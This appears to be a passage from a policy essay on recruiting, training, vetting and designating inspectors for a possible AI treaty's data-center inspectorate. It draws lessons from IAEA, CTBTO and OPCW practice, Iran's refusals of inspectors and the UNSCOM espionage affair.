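If the chip leaves the server, someone has to seal it in a numbered bag and record every handover. If the host refuses to let it leave the building, the inspector has to negotiate, perhaps for a test on the premises with both sides watching. The inspector will also want to talk to the technician who last worked on the machine. Asking "What happened to this server?" may bring an unexpected answer, whereas "When did you swap this chip?" is an accusation and may end the conversation. In the inspection report, the inspector should describe the brighter solder at one corner of the chip and include the host's explanation and the repair ticket, but should not write that the host replaced the chip, because that would be a guess.

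Few employers outside inspectorates teach all of this, so even very experienced recruits need a course.

### How the IAEA trains its inspectors

The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors used to last three months. Around 2010, the IAEA described a class of thirteen new inspectors who studied the safeguards system and the law behind it, learned to use the agency's field equipment, and practiced recording results for headquarters. They took written and oral tests, which included a question on the Additional Protocol, and finished with a practice inspection at a working nuclear power plant.

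The trainees already had nuclear experience. One had worked for Mexico's nuclear safety commission, and another had spent 20 years at Indonesia's atomic energy agency, yet the Indonesian engineer reported learning about legal and technical matters that were entirely new. A career in running reactors safely gives people little practice at looking for undeclared work. Therese Renis, an inspector who taught part of the course, explained that inspectors who audit a plant's books must also watch for signs of it.

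By 2026 the program had grown to six months. The IAEA's job notice doesn't explain the increase. Some of it may come from counting courses that inspectors used to take later, but the job has also grown, and inspectors now review remote-monitoring data as well as visiting plants.

Renis said the course could only prepare new inspectors to start work in the field. They learn the rest on inspections with experienced colleagues. A new inspector can memorize the rules for checking a seal in a day, but it takes longer to learn to judge whether a plant manager's delay is ordinary disorganization or worth writing down.

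The IAEA also depends on its member states for places to practice, since it has no power plants of its own. Since 1980, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico have taught its inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium using real nuclear material. An AI inspectorate would similarly need to borrow a working data center.

### Part-time training at the CTBTO

The CTBTO's surrogate inspectors have other jobs and can't leave them for six months, so the organization splits their training into short courses spread over several years. Its *Information and guidance for candidates for the 3rd OSI training cycle* (OSI stands for on-site inspection) sets out the plan for the group that began training in October 2016.

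| Block | Courses | Weeks offered | Weeks for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Two-week introduction; one week each on health and safety, on visual search and radiation methods, and on rapid deployment and field support | 5 | 5 |
| Advanced | Three-week advanced course; technical courses of one or two weeks on seismic methods, other geophysics, radioactive particles and gases, visual search, and flights over the area | 10 | About 6 at most |
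| Leadership and field exercise | One week on leadership and "soft skills"; two weeks in the field | 3 | 3 |

The courses totaled 18 weeks, and any one person would attend at most about 15. Over the planned three and a half years, that is a little more than four weeks a year, which an employer can probably spare. Trainees prepared for each course online and had to promise to be available for the whole cycle. The CTBTO planned to finish the cycle in spring 2020 but finished it in 2021, and the pandemic probably caused much of the delay.

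Everyone took the introductory block before the specialized courses, so a seismologist learned something about radiation and a radiation expert learned how to set up a camp. This order makes sense for a team of 40 people who have to rely on one another's results in the field.

When training runs in separate cycles, an expert who misses the start of one may wait years for the next. The CTBTO has since turned the third cycle into a continuing "linear" program. According to the CTBTO, newcomers can join partway through after taking an introductory course that it holds every two years, and people already on the roster take refresher courses.

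CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* describes the linear program's first two courses, held in Austria in late 2023. The introductory course had 36 trainees from 17 countries. They role-played negotiations over managed access and entry to the country, then carried out a field mission they had planned themselves. On the way, they had to bargain with an instructor playing a representative of the inspected state.

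A week later, 77 trainees took the health and safety course. In one exercise, they collected samples in an area where instructors had simulated radioactive contamination with a powder. The powder glows under ultraviolet light, so trainees could see exactly where they had contaminated themselves. After the final field mission, they handed over their tablets, memory sticks and samples, wrote a report and briefed the rest of the class. Austria's armed forces provided part of the training ground and taught convoy driving and mine awareness, and a nearby laboratory supplied radiation experts.

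Much of the classroom work has moved online. *Enhancing On-Site Inspection Training through Online and Computer-Based Training*, by Gonzalez, Solomons and Wangari, describes more than 35 modules of 60 to 90 minutes each, plus tutorials as short as five minutes. Trainees can also spend two to four weeks practicing with the inspectors' software on remote computers. Every year the CTBTO reviews what each surrogate inspector has completed, and it marks those due for a refresher as "pending" on the roster until they show they are still competent.

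Trainees rate the online and computer-based tools 4.65 out of 5 on average. This suggests that they like the tools, but it doesn't show whether people who complete the modules inspect any better than people who don't. Gonzalez and colleagues nonetheless take the ratings as confirmation that the tools are useful.

### Rehearsing a whole inspection

Courses can teach each task separately, but inspections often go wrong where one person's task meets another's. The CTBTO has held three large field exercises to look for such problems, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026.

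The exercise in Jordan took four years to prepare. Over five weeks, inspectors searched nearly 1,000 square kilometers near the Dead Sea for the site of an imaginary nuclear explosion. More than 200 people took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment. To make the scenario realistic, the planners worked out what the organization's worldwide sensors would have detected from a real test, then set up matching conditions on the ground, according to *On-site inspections* (Oleson, 2015).

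Before the exercise in Jordan, the CTBTO rehearsed the phases of an inspection separately. In April 2012 its staff practiced launching one, mostly from a command post. That September, more than 90 people practiced the beginning and end of a visit. They moved 65 tonnes of equipment, put up 17 tents, had their instruments checked on arrival, negotiated with the host and held a press conference. Sweeney (2013) writes in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* that participants found clear progress since 2008, but that health and safety and the checking of equipment at the base needed more attention. The team also practiced drafting its findings, but it had taken no measurements, so this was a weak test. A third rehearsal, planned for May and June 2013, was meant to fill that gap and leave about 18 months to fix problems before Jordan.

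The participants could make their own decisions and deal with the consequences, which the CTBTO calls "free play". For the third rehearsal, planners wanted the team to choose its instruments based on the evidence. Otherwise, people tend to bring out equipment because somebody wants to see it demonstrated.

After the exercise in Jordan, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said it was hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion (Global Issues, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). The exercise doesn't support so strong a claim. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 permitted techniques, some of them with equipment or help from member states. They did not drill, although a sample from underground could be the most direct proof of a test. The planners also chose not to rehearse the whole launch. This team had years to prepare, while a real one would have to reach the country within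 six days of the request.

In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik describe how developed each technique was when they were planning the Namibia exercise. The table gives some examples.

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Expected for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for aftershocks | 30 stations | 50 stations | Available, with data sent back remotely |
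| Measuring radioactive xenon | Not used | Used, with states' help | Available |
| Measuring argon-37, a gas that an underground explosion can produce | Demonstration only | Used, with states' help | Laboratory analysis available; field equipment in development |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited use | Full use | Available |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | A concept only |

After 18 years of large exercises, inspectors had still never practiced drilling, which is expensive and awkward to rehearse. An AI inspectorate might likewise be tempted to postpone awkward tasks, such as re-running a company's training job on computers that neither side controls.

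By mid-October, teams in the Namibia exercise had begun searching about 900 square kilometers of the Erongo region, according to Hartman (2026), *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. The N$150 million in the headline is roughly US$9 million. On November 16, four days before the planned end, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said in a Kommersant interview, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), that the exercise was still under way and that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

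The planners asked outside experts to help write the scenario and had others review it. They placed evidence around the search area and prepared events that they could use to speed up or disturb the inspectors. Participants outside the inspection team played the inspected state and the governments that had asked for the inspection. The exercise involved no nuclear material, and the data came from a computer. According to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026), the area has uranium mines and naturally uranium-rich soil, so inspectors would have had to tell ordinary radiation from the kind they were looking for.

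The CTBTO does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the inspectors did. For now, the lessons come from the earlier exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. A paper on those exercises by CTBTO research fellows recommends better logistics, better ways of combining data and more training in the regions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

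### An illustrative course for a model evaluator

Nobody has trained an inspector for an AI treaty. The course below is an illustration, and the durations given are guesses based on the nuclear programs. It would train a model evaluator from an AI safety institute to be a useful member of a five-person team that inspects data centers.

The course lasts 16 weeks, about as long as the CTBTO's training for one person and ten weeks shorter than the IAEA's. MIRI's draft treaty gives states 120 days to declare their chips, so a class that started when such a treaty took effect would finish just before the first declarations were due.

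| Weeks | Subject | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The treaty, access rules and inspectors' rights | Decide which of 20 requests a host must grant, and cite the clause |
| 3–5 | Power, cooling, networks and safety in a data center | Find the cable and the power feed that instructors have left off a floor plan |
| 6–8 | Chips, servers and seals | Pick out the substituted chips on a bench of 100, and the one seal that someone has opened |
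| 9–10 | Logs and chain of custody | Copy a week of logs so that a second trainee, playing the host, cannot dispute the copy |
| 11 | Checking declared work | Find the two false entries in a register of 50 jobs |
| 12–13 | Interviewing, negotiation and report writing | Question a technician through an interpreter, then write up only what the evidence supports |
| 14–15 | Mock inspection | Inspect a hall from arrival to final meeting |
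| 16 | Review | Repeat any failed test with new material |

An evaluator would find week 11 the easiest and could help teach it. The hardware weeks would be the hardest. Three weeks should be enough for a programmer to learn to assist a hardware-security engineer and to recognize when a problem needs one, but not to become one. Technical recruits may underestimate the importance of the treaty test. An inspector who demands something the treaty doesn't allow gives the host a legitimate reason to stop the visit.

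For the mock inspection, the inspectorate borrows a hall with 50 servers and 400 chips. The "host" has declared that the hall runs only inference. The planners have replaced eight chips with a cheaper model, run one cable that isn't on the plan, and labeled a two-day training job as inference. The logs also have a four-hour gap caused by a real power failure.

Data-center engineers and a lawyer play the host, with instructions to be polite and slow. On the third day they close a storage room on security grounds. The trainees must decide for themselves whether to accept this, argue about it for the rest of the day, or suggest another way to show that the room contains no working chips, such as a meter on its power cable.

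The team examines a random sample of 120 chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the eight substitutes is

1 − C(392, 120) / C(400, 120) ≈ 0.94.

So even a team that makes no mistakes will miss all eight about once in 18 inspections. Examiners should therefore mark how the team drew its sample and examined the chips, as well as whether it caught the cheat. The 120 chips would be spread over about 47 of the 50 servers. Opening those servers, at half an hour each, would take about 24 hours of work, or three or four of the ten days.

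Some teams should get a hall with no violation in it. If every exercise contains a hidden training run, trainees soon learn that they can pass by accusing the host, and they may take this habit to their first real inspection. The exercise includes a power failure for the same reason. A team does well if it reports the gap in the logs, records the host's explanation and checks it against the electricity meter, rather than calling the gap proof that evidence was deleted.

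The shortage of places to practice could delay the whole inspectorate. The 320 inspectors in the earlier sizing example would form 64 teams of five. Putting each team through one two-week mock inspection would take almost two and a half years in a single hall, and about six months even with five halls. The CTBTO's 77 trainees in 2023 took up its whole training center. Governments could lend halls in their national laboratories, and companies could lend new ones for a few weeks between installing the chips and opening to customers.

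### Different courses for other specialists

A chip engineer should not spend three weeks learning to recognize chips, and a customs analyst may rarely enter a data center. Both still need training in the treaty and the rules of evidence, and both need the mock inspection. The table shows one possible way to divide the same 16 weeks.

| Subject | Model evaluator | Chip engineer | Customs analyst |
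|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and access rules | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data-center power, cooling and networks | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips, servers and seals | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Logs and chain of custody | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking declared work | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Tracing sales and finding undeclared sites | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Interviewing, negotiation and reports | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mock inspection and review | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The chip engineer gets four weeks on declared work because a genuine chip can still have been used for something forbidden. By the end, the engineer should be able to read a job register and explain how training and inference differ in power use and why a repeated calculation may not match the original in the last digits. The engineer can teach the others during the hardware weeks.

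The customs analyst already knows invoices and shipping routes, and spends three weeks learning how factories make, test and number chips. The two weeks on tracing cover subjects that customs work doesn't, such as satellite images, power contracts and how to calculate the combined weight of weak evidence. The mock inspection starts at a desk, with several hundred sales and shipping records in which one buyer is a front company. The test is to write a request for a visit that a skeptical lawyer would approve. The analyst then joins a team at the suspected warehouse, where the boxes may hold real servers or empty replicas like those in the Super Micro case.

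### Keeping the course up to date

The weeks of training on hardware could be out of date in two years, though the rules for interviewing a technician or sealing a bag will probably change little in ten. Inspectors who trained on air-cooled servers with eight chips each would not know how to inspect one of NVIDIA's newer systems, which connects 72 chips in a single liquid-cooled rack. Opening part of it may require disconnecting coolant lines, and the half-hour estimate for each server would no longer apply.

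The course needs new reference photographs, serial-number formats, firmware details and power figures for each new generation of chips. The lessons on declared work also need revision when developers change how they train models, because the patterns that identify a training run can change within a year. Someone at headquarters has to be responsible for these updates, and chip makers would have to supply samples before the chips reach declared sites.

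Airlines deal with a similar problem by requiring pilots to qualify separately for each type of large aircraft. An AI inspectorate could give its inspectors a short practical test on each new chip model. An inspector who hadn't passed could still visit the site but would not examine those chips. The CTBTO's "pending" status would suit such inspectors, particularly outside experts whose ordinary jobs involve only one company's hardware.

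### Finding out whether the training worked

Measuring how often trainees miss a substituted chip and how often they wrongly flag a genuine one would be more useful than collecting course ratings, because the inspectorate uses those error rates in its calculations. In the earlier sampling example, recognizing only half of the swapped chips cut the chance of finding one from 95 to 78 percent. Recognizing 90 percent of them would cut it only to 93 percent. Training that raises recognition from 50 to 90 percent therefore helps much more than training that raises it further.

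False alarms take more work to measure because they should be rare. If a class of 20 examines 3,000 genuine chips, or 150 per trainee, and flags none, the inspectorate can be about 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate is below one in a thousand. This assumes that the trainees are about equally careful, so instructors should also look at individual results.

The inspectorate should give the same tests to some engineers who haven't taken the course. If they spot substitutes as well as the trainees do, the hardware weeks are too long for people with their background. The inspectorate should also retest inspectors without warning after six months, since people may pass an exam in week 8 and forget the material before they need it.

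For the skills that are harder to score, instructors could send two teams separately into the same hall and compare their reports. A lawyer who hasn't seen the hall could then argue the host's side against each report and mark every statement that the evidence doesn't support. One team may report a violation and the other an innocent repair just because one of them was careless, but if pairs of teams keep disagreeing about the same kind of evidence, the manual is more likely at fault.

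## Clearances, confidentiality and acceptance by inspected states

An inspector who passes every test still needs the host state's permission to enter. A security clearance shows only that one government has checked someone's background and trusts them with classified information, and it may make another government trust them less. For Britain's Developed Vetting clearance, trained investigators interview the candidate and the candidate's referees. Officials also review the candidate's finances and check the records of the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, according to the UK government's *National security vetting*. A Chinese official who heard that an inspector had this clearance would learn mainly that British intelligence had looked closely at the inspector and approved.

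### What institute staff may see

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets vetting requirements for each post, and some posts need no clearance. The residence periods in the table come from AISI's *Careers* page, and the access rules come from the UK government.

| Check | Recent UK residence usually needed | Classified material it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (not a formal clearance) | No fixed period | OFFICIAL; SECRET only in exceptional cases, under supervision and with written permission |
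| Counter Terrorist Check | At least 2 years | No higher level of secrets; it covers posts close to people, places or information that terrorists might target |
| Security Check | At least 2 years | SECRET, without supervision; TOP SECRET occasionally, under supervision |
| Developed Vetting | At least 10 years | TOP SECRET, including codeword material |

Some posts have stricter requirements. In July 2026 the institute advertised for a security engineer (AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*) and a manager for its chemical and biological research (AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*). Both required the Security Check, for which candidates should normally have lived in Britain for five years.

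The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, whereas its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. But its *Workstream Lead* advertisement applied the civil service rules to the people who lead its research teams, and offered them no visas. Its *Research Scientist* advertisement, an undated notice for a post that required Developed Vetting, describes that clearance as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

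Suppose that three AISI employees want to help investigate a suspected undeclared data center. A machine-learning researcher who moved from Toronto 18 months ago has passed only the baseline check, so this person can test models but could not normally read a SECRET assessment of a Chinese chip. A security engineer with the Security Check could work with that assessment routinely. Neither could read an intercepted message marked TOP SECRET with a codeword, a label that limits especially sensitive intelligence to a few readers. A biologist with Developed Vetting could read the message if the job required it, but might not understand the information about chips.

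Britain's Security Check and Developed Vetting clearances can give access to some foreign material, but the country that owns the material decides who sees it. A British biologist with either clearance could not count on seeing American satellite images, for example. An international inspectorate would have this difficulty with every member state, because each would decide which inspectors could see its material. The inspectorate could not run background investigations like Britain's because it would have no police or intelligence service, and no government would want a foreign agency interviewing its citizens' neighbors.

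### Rules that take the place of a clearance

The IAEA's checks on candidates are light by comparison. It may check references and backgrounds, and it relies on a rule, repeated in its job notices, that staff may not accept instructions from any authority outside the agency. A reference check may expose a false résumé but is unlikely to expose a spy, so the agency limits how much any one person can learn.

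Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, the agency may share specific information about a state only with its own governing board and with staff who need it for their work. A state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises and have inspectors read them there. In the United States, a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires a nuclear company to show relevant classified information to an IAEA representative who has written authorization from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government can thus let a foreigner see particular secrets for a particular purpose without granting a general clearance.

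Wider access for inspectors usually brings demands for more secrecy. When the IAEA's board considered the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's weapons program, members wanted strict confidentiality rules for the extra information that inspectors would collect, according to the IAEA's record of its 1997 General Conference.

The OPCW has much more detailed rules. It sorts confidential information into three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected (OPCW, 2017). Each label begins with the organization's initials so that nobody confuses it with a national classification. The highest level can cover site plans, photographs, process data, and lists of customers with the quantities each one bought. Much of this can stay at the plant, where inspectors use it during the visit. Inspectors are not allowed to record unrelated secrets they come across.

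Each job description at the OPCW specifies what confidential information the holder may see. The organization must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to information about that state. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, though the annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date. Most AI models would lose their commercial value within five years, but information about a security flaw in a chip that data centers still use might stay valuable for longer.

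If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. Former staff can face a written censure, a ban on future employment at the organization and the loss of financial entitlements, such as money from its provident fund. In a serious case, the director-general can also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. These penalties might not deter an engineer whom a rival developer offered $3 million a year. An AI treaty should therefore require every member to make such leaks a crime.

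Companies would probably also want compensation for leaks. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and a developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model might reject that rule. But no treaty organization with a budget of a few hundred million euros could insure a secret of that value, so it would have to avoid holding such secrets.

Outsiders can steal information even if every employee is loyal. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters with a car full of equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An AI inspectorate would be an even more attractive target if it kept logs from every large data center. It could encrypt the files and keep the most sensitive ones on computers with no outside connection, but leaving the logs with the host and taking only hashes would be safer.

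### Accepting and refusing inspectors

Designation is the procedure by which a state is told the name of a proposed inspector and may accept or refuse that person. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the IAEA's founding statute requires the agency only to consult the state. The model safeguards agreement, however, gives the state a veto. Inspectors are therefore "approved by the inspected", as a heading in the Nuclear Policy 101 slides puts it.

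The agency's director general sends the state each candidate's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object at any later time without having to prove misconduct. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. According to the IAEA's guidance for governments, the agency must also name the inspectors in its advance notice for most visits, so the state has time to find out about them.

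If 50 states each had to approve 320 AI inspectors, they would make 16,000 decisions, and a slow ministry could delay inspections without refusing anyone. The IAEA's Additional Protocol limits such delays by treating silence as consent. Once the agency's board has approved an inspector, a state with a protocol has three months to object. If it doesn't, the designation takes effect.

The test-ban treaty has a similar rule for its list of inspectors. Governments and the organization propose names, and each state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. Rejected inspectors cannot take part in inspections in that state. But once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone on the team from the list. If a state rejects so many people that the organization cannot assemble a team, the director-general refers the problem to the Executive Council.

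The test-ban treaty also bars nationals of the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection from joining the team. This is sensible for nuclear tests, since many countries have seismologists. If the United States requested an inspection of a Chinese data center under the same rule, the team could not include anyone from the two countries with the most AI expertise.

### Iran's refusals

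Iran has several times used its right to refuse inspectors. In January 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions, Iran barred 38 of them, and the IAEA said it still had enough people to do its work.

Iran's refusals in 2023 did more damage. In September, days after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticized Iran at the agency's board, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, who diplomats said were French and German. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that this and an earlier withdrawal had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. Some were experts on uranium enrichment, the most sensitive part of Iran's nuclear program.

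Iran replied that the agreement allowed this and that it still accepted more than a hundred other inspectors. Grossi acknowledged the legal right but said Iran had used it in a way that seriously affected the agency's work, particularly at the enrichment plants. Outsiders can't measure the effect, because inspections continued and the agency doesn't publish what a better team might have noticed. But the agency could not quickly replace people who had spent years learning how those plants normally ran.

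In November 2024, Iran told Grossi that it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors. The board censured Iran later that month, and Iran did not accept them. The dispute became a minor one after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and inspectors left the country. A few returned in August, but by February 2026 the agency had stopped all field verification there. The earlier refusals did not cause the halt, and a better designation rule would not have prevented it.

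An AI treaty could make selective refusals harder by letting a state refuse any individual but requiring it to keep a minimum number of accepted inspectors in each specialty. The minimum would have to take experience into account, or a state could refuse the five people who understood its largest training cluster and accept five beginners.

### The espionage affair in Iraq

States sometimes have good reason to distrust inspectors. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission depended on governments for equipment and information, and most of its inspectors were experts on loan whose governments kept paying them.

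Iraq complained for years that the Americans among the UN Special Commission's weapons inspectors were spies. It expelled them in November 1997, though they returned within weeks. In January 1998 it blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, because too many of its members were American or British. Many governments regarded the complaints as an excuse, since Iraq had lied repeatedly about its weapons. Then, in January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq.

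From 1996, the commission's own inspectors carried equipment that recorded Iraqi communications, to learn how Iraqi units moved forbidden items before inspections. Investigating this concealment was part of the commission's job. The United States, Britain and Israel helped with the operation. Ritter later described it in detail, and American officials confirmed to reporters that US intelligence had taken part.

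The most damaging report came that March in The Washington Post. Citing unnamed officials, the newspaper reported that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's remote cameras, without telling the commission.

People who were involved still disagree about how much the commission's leaders knew. Ritter accused Richard Butler, its last head, of letting the United States take control of the eavesdropping, and Butler denied that the commission had spied for any government. Rolf Ekéus, who led it until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and others had pressed inspectors for information outside their task, including Saddam Hussein's movements. Accounts also differ on whether Washington used the intercepts to choose targets when American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998.

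The inspectors left just before that bombing, and Iraq never let the commission return. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led it, insisted that it would accept intelligence from governments but give them none. Its inspectors first entered Iraq in November 2002, almost four years after the commission's had left. Iraq had its own reasons for keeping inspectors out, but the spying gave it an argument that other governments took seriously.

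An AI inspectorate would be open to the same abuse, since its network taps and power meters would sit inside data centers for years. A government that supplied the equipment for a rival's data centers could hide a transmitter in it. If the inspectorate bought the parts itself and let the host take apart a random sample, it would be much harder to repeat what the United States reportedly did with the cameras.

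### Trade secrets and former employers

An AI inspector could learn information worth a great deal of money. Checking a training run by repeating part of it requires loading a saved copy of the model, including its weights, which are the result of the whole run. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Hardware engineers might need a chip's design files to recognize a change to the chip, and job records contain customers' names.

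Many qualified inspectors would also have worked for a competitor of the company they were inspecting. The AI Security Institute has advertised that its senior researchers came from companies including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. This experience is useful for testing models, but a Chinese developer would not want a former OpenAI engineer to examine its training code.

Guards can search inspectors for a drive containing model weights, but a search can't stop inspectors from remembering what they learn. For example, an engineer who notices that a rival has halved the cost of training by changing one step will remember the change. Ideas therefore need different protection from weights.

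Weights are easier to keep confidential, because inspectors do not need to see them. A sealed computer on the host's premises can repeat a sample of the work and display only "match" or "no match". The detector in the British and Norwegian warhead rehearsals likewise hid its measurements and showed only whether an object had passed. Each answer gives inspectors at most one bit, so the 3,200 checks in the example from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would give them at most 3,200 bits. The weights of the trillion-parameter model in that example contain 8 × 10^12 bits.

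This protection fails if inspectors can ask whatever they like. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole number between one and a million, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. An inspector could use them to work out exactly how many customers a developer has, for example. The treaty should therefore fix the questions in advance. Even then, a "no match" may force the host to disclose more data, because a rounding error can also cause one. Both sides would also have to trust the device, as with any other inspection equipment.

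Inspection teams should divide up the work to protect customer data. The hardware engineer who opens servers doesn't need the job records, and the machine-learning engineer can work from records in which code numbers replace the customers' names. But when the work is divided, nobody may notice a connection between two pieces of evidence. A forensics examiner might see a late-night delivery in the door log without knowing that a suspicious job began the next morning. At least one person on each team must see both sets of records, and the inspectorate should check that person's finances and past employment most carefully.

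A cooling-off period is the main protection for confidential ideas. The inspectorate could bar new recruits from inspecting a former employer or its competitors for two years, to give their loyalties time to weaken. It could also bar departing inspectors from working for an AI developer for a similar time, so that the secrets they know have time to lose value. Both rules have a serious drawback in a field where knowledge is stale after two years. Recruits could spend the waiting period designing tests or teaching courses, but the inspectorate would have to pay departing specialists well to stay out of the industry.

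Mixed-nationality teams protect against a different danger, that one government will direct an inspection for its own purposes. Colleagues from other countries may notice if a member asks odd questions or carries unfamiliar equipment. But the UN Special Commission had inspectors from dozens of countries, and American intelligence still got into its camera system. Mixed teams also give more governments a citizen who has seen the host's secrets.

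Each of these rules reduces the number of people whom the inspectorate can send. Suppose that 32 of its inspectors have run large training jobs, as in the earlier pay example, and that 12 are American, 8 are Chinese and 12 come from elsewhere. China refuses the Americans, along with six of the others who once worked for American developers. If the treaty also keeps inspectors away from their own countries, the number left for China is

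32 − 12 − 6 − 8 = 6.

If China has 80 sites, each inspected four times a year for eight days, and a specialist in training large models joins every second visit, the specialists' work takes 80 × 4 × ½ × 8 = 1,280 days a year. Six specialists who each spend 100 days a year in the field can cover 600. If China also accepted anyone who had left an American developer more than two years earlier, and this added four specialists, the ten could cover 1,000 days. The inspectorate would still have to recruit three more from the few countries outside the United States and China where anyone trains large models.

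## Building an inspectorate from the existing institutes

Engineers who have run large training jobs are scarce, but people who already work on AI verification are much scarcer. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Tom Milton, August 2026) estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time, on fewer than a dozen projects. The field had spent less than £15 million in total. Fifteen people would fill three inspection teams of the size assumed earlier, but most of them probably build equipment, which is a different job from inspecting a site whose owner may be hiding something.

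Milton runs Amodo, the Sheffield firm with a pilot system for re-running AI workloads, so he gains if governments see the field as neglected, but other descriptions match his. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop attended by about 40 people and reports that the field is short of talent and money. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) also refers to "a small group of engineers". The workshop in May 2026 drew over 100 people, so interest has grown, but many of the attendees probably have other jobs.

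Cankaya found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for a treaty. That may be starting to change, since Shih and colleagues include several Chinese scholars.

A government that wanted an inspectorate would therefore have to retrain people from other fields. It could put them in an existing institute, create a separate body that borrows the institutes' evaluators, or begin with joint teams from two or more states.

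### Enlarging an institute

The British institute, AISI, already has offices, secure computers and permission to hire specialists quickly. Its first verification hires would fill roles missing from its published job descriptions: a hardware-security engineer, a data-center engineer, a forensics examiner and a treaty lawyer. A team of ten could perhaps start work in six to nine months.

Milton wants AISI to set up such a team. It would begin by reviewing other groups' pilots and trying to disguise training as inference, which would cost little and use skills AISI has. Later it would award grants and host experiments with companies and other governments. Milton suggests that even a £10 million project (about a sixth of AISI's average annual budget) would put Britain in the lead. Milton also expects verification equipment to become a valuable export, but this depends on demand that hardly exists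 yet.

According to Lawfare, the institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated how organizations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data they keep private from one another. Inspectors would need something similar to check a developer's records without reading them.

There is nevertheless a serious case for keeping the institutes out of verification, because they depend on developers' cooperation. In May, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American center unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). If the center accused one of these companies of an illegal training run, the company could stop sharing its models, so staff would have a reason to word a doubtful finding mildly.

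Legislation could fix that. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes new rules for frontier models and data centers that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July. But an American law would give the center no rights in China, and it would not persuade Beijing that the center judges American companies strictly.

The institutes also serve national governments. *AI needs trust*, an article in the magazine of Australia's Lowy Institute, points out that a verifier from a country with leading AI developers might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower, though they warn against overstretching its technical staff. China might not agree, given AISI's ties to British intelligence and American companies.

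The Lowy article argues for Australia instead. The country has no frontier developers to protect, and it hosts 21 of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities. Its safeguards office has expertise in nuclear and chemical verification, and the staff of its new AI institute, which has A$29.9 million over four years, understand AI models. Neither body is responsible for verifying AI agreements. The article proposes that the two jointly plan a research program and that the government support voluntary trials in data centers, of which Australia has 160.

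The article concedes that the United States and China are unlikely to trust Australia equally, because Australia is a US ally. Australia also has no frontier developers, so few people there have run very large training jobs. It would be a good place to test power meters and rehearse visits, but it would have to bring in some of the machine-learning specialists from abroad.

These objections rule out having an institute employ the inspectors for a treaty with many members. They matter less if the institute develops methods and trains people, because other governments can examine a method before they accept it.

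### A separate body with borrowed staff

The United States built its On-Site Inspection Agency this way after signing the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union. The dates below come mainly from Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997) and a longer history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 8, 1987 | The two leaders sign the treaty |
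| January 15, 1988 | President Reagan orders the creation of an inspection agency |
| January 26 | The Defense Department establishes it on paper |
| February 1 | Brigadier General Roland Lajoie becomes director |
| February 8 | About 40 staff start work in temporary offices |
| Mid-March | The agency has identified 200 inspectors, including 20 team chiefs |
| April 7 | Practice inspections begin |
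| June 1 | The treaty takes effect |
| July 1 | The first inspections begin |

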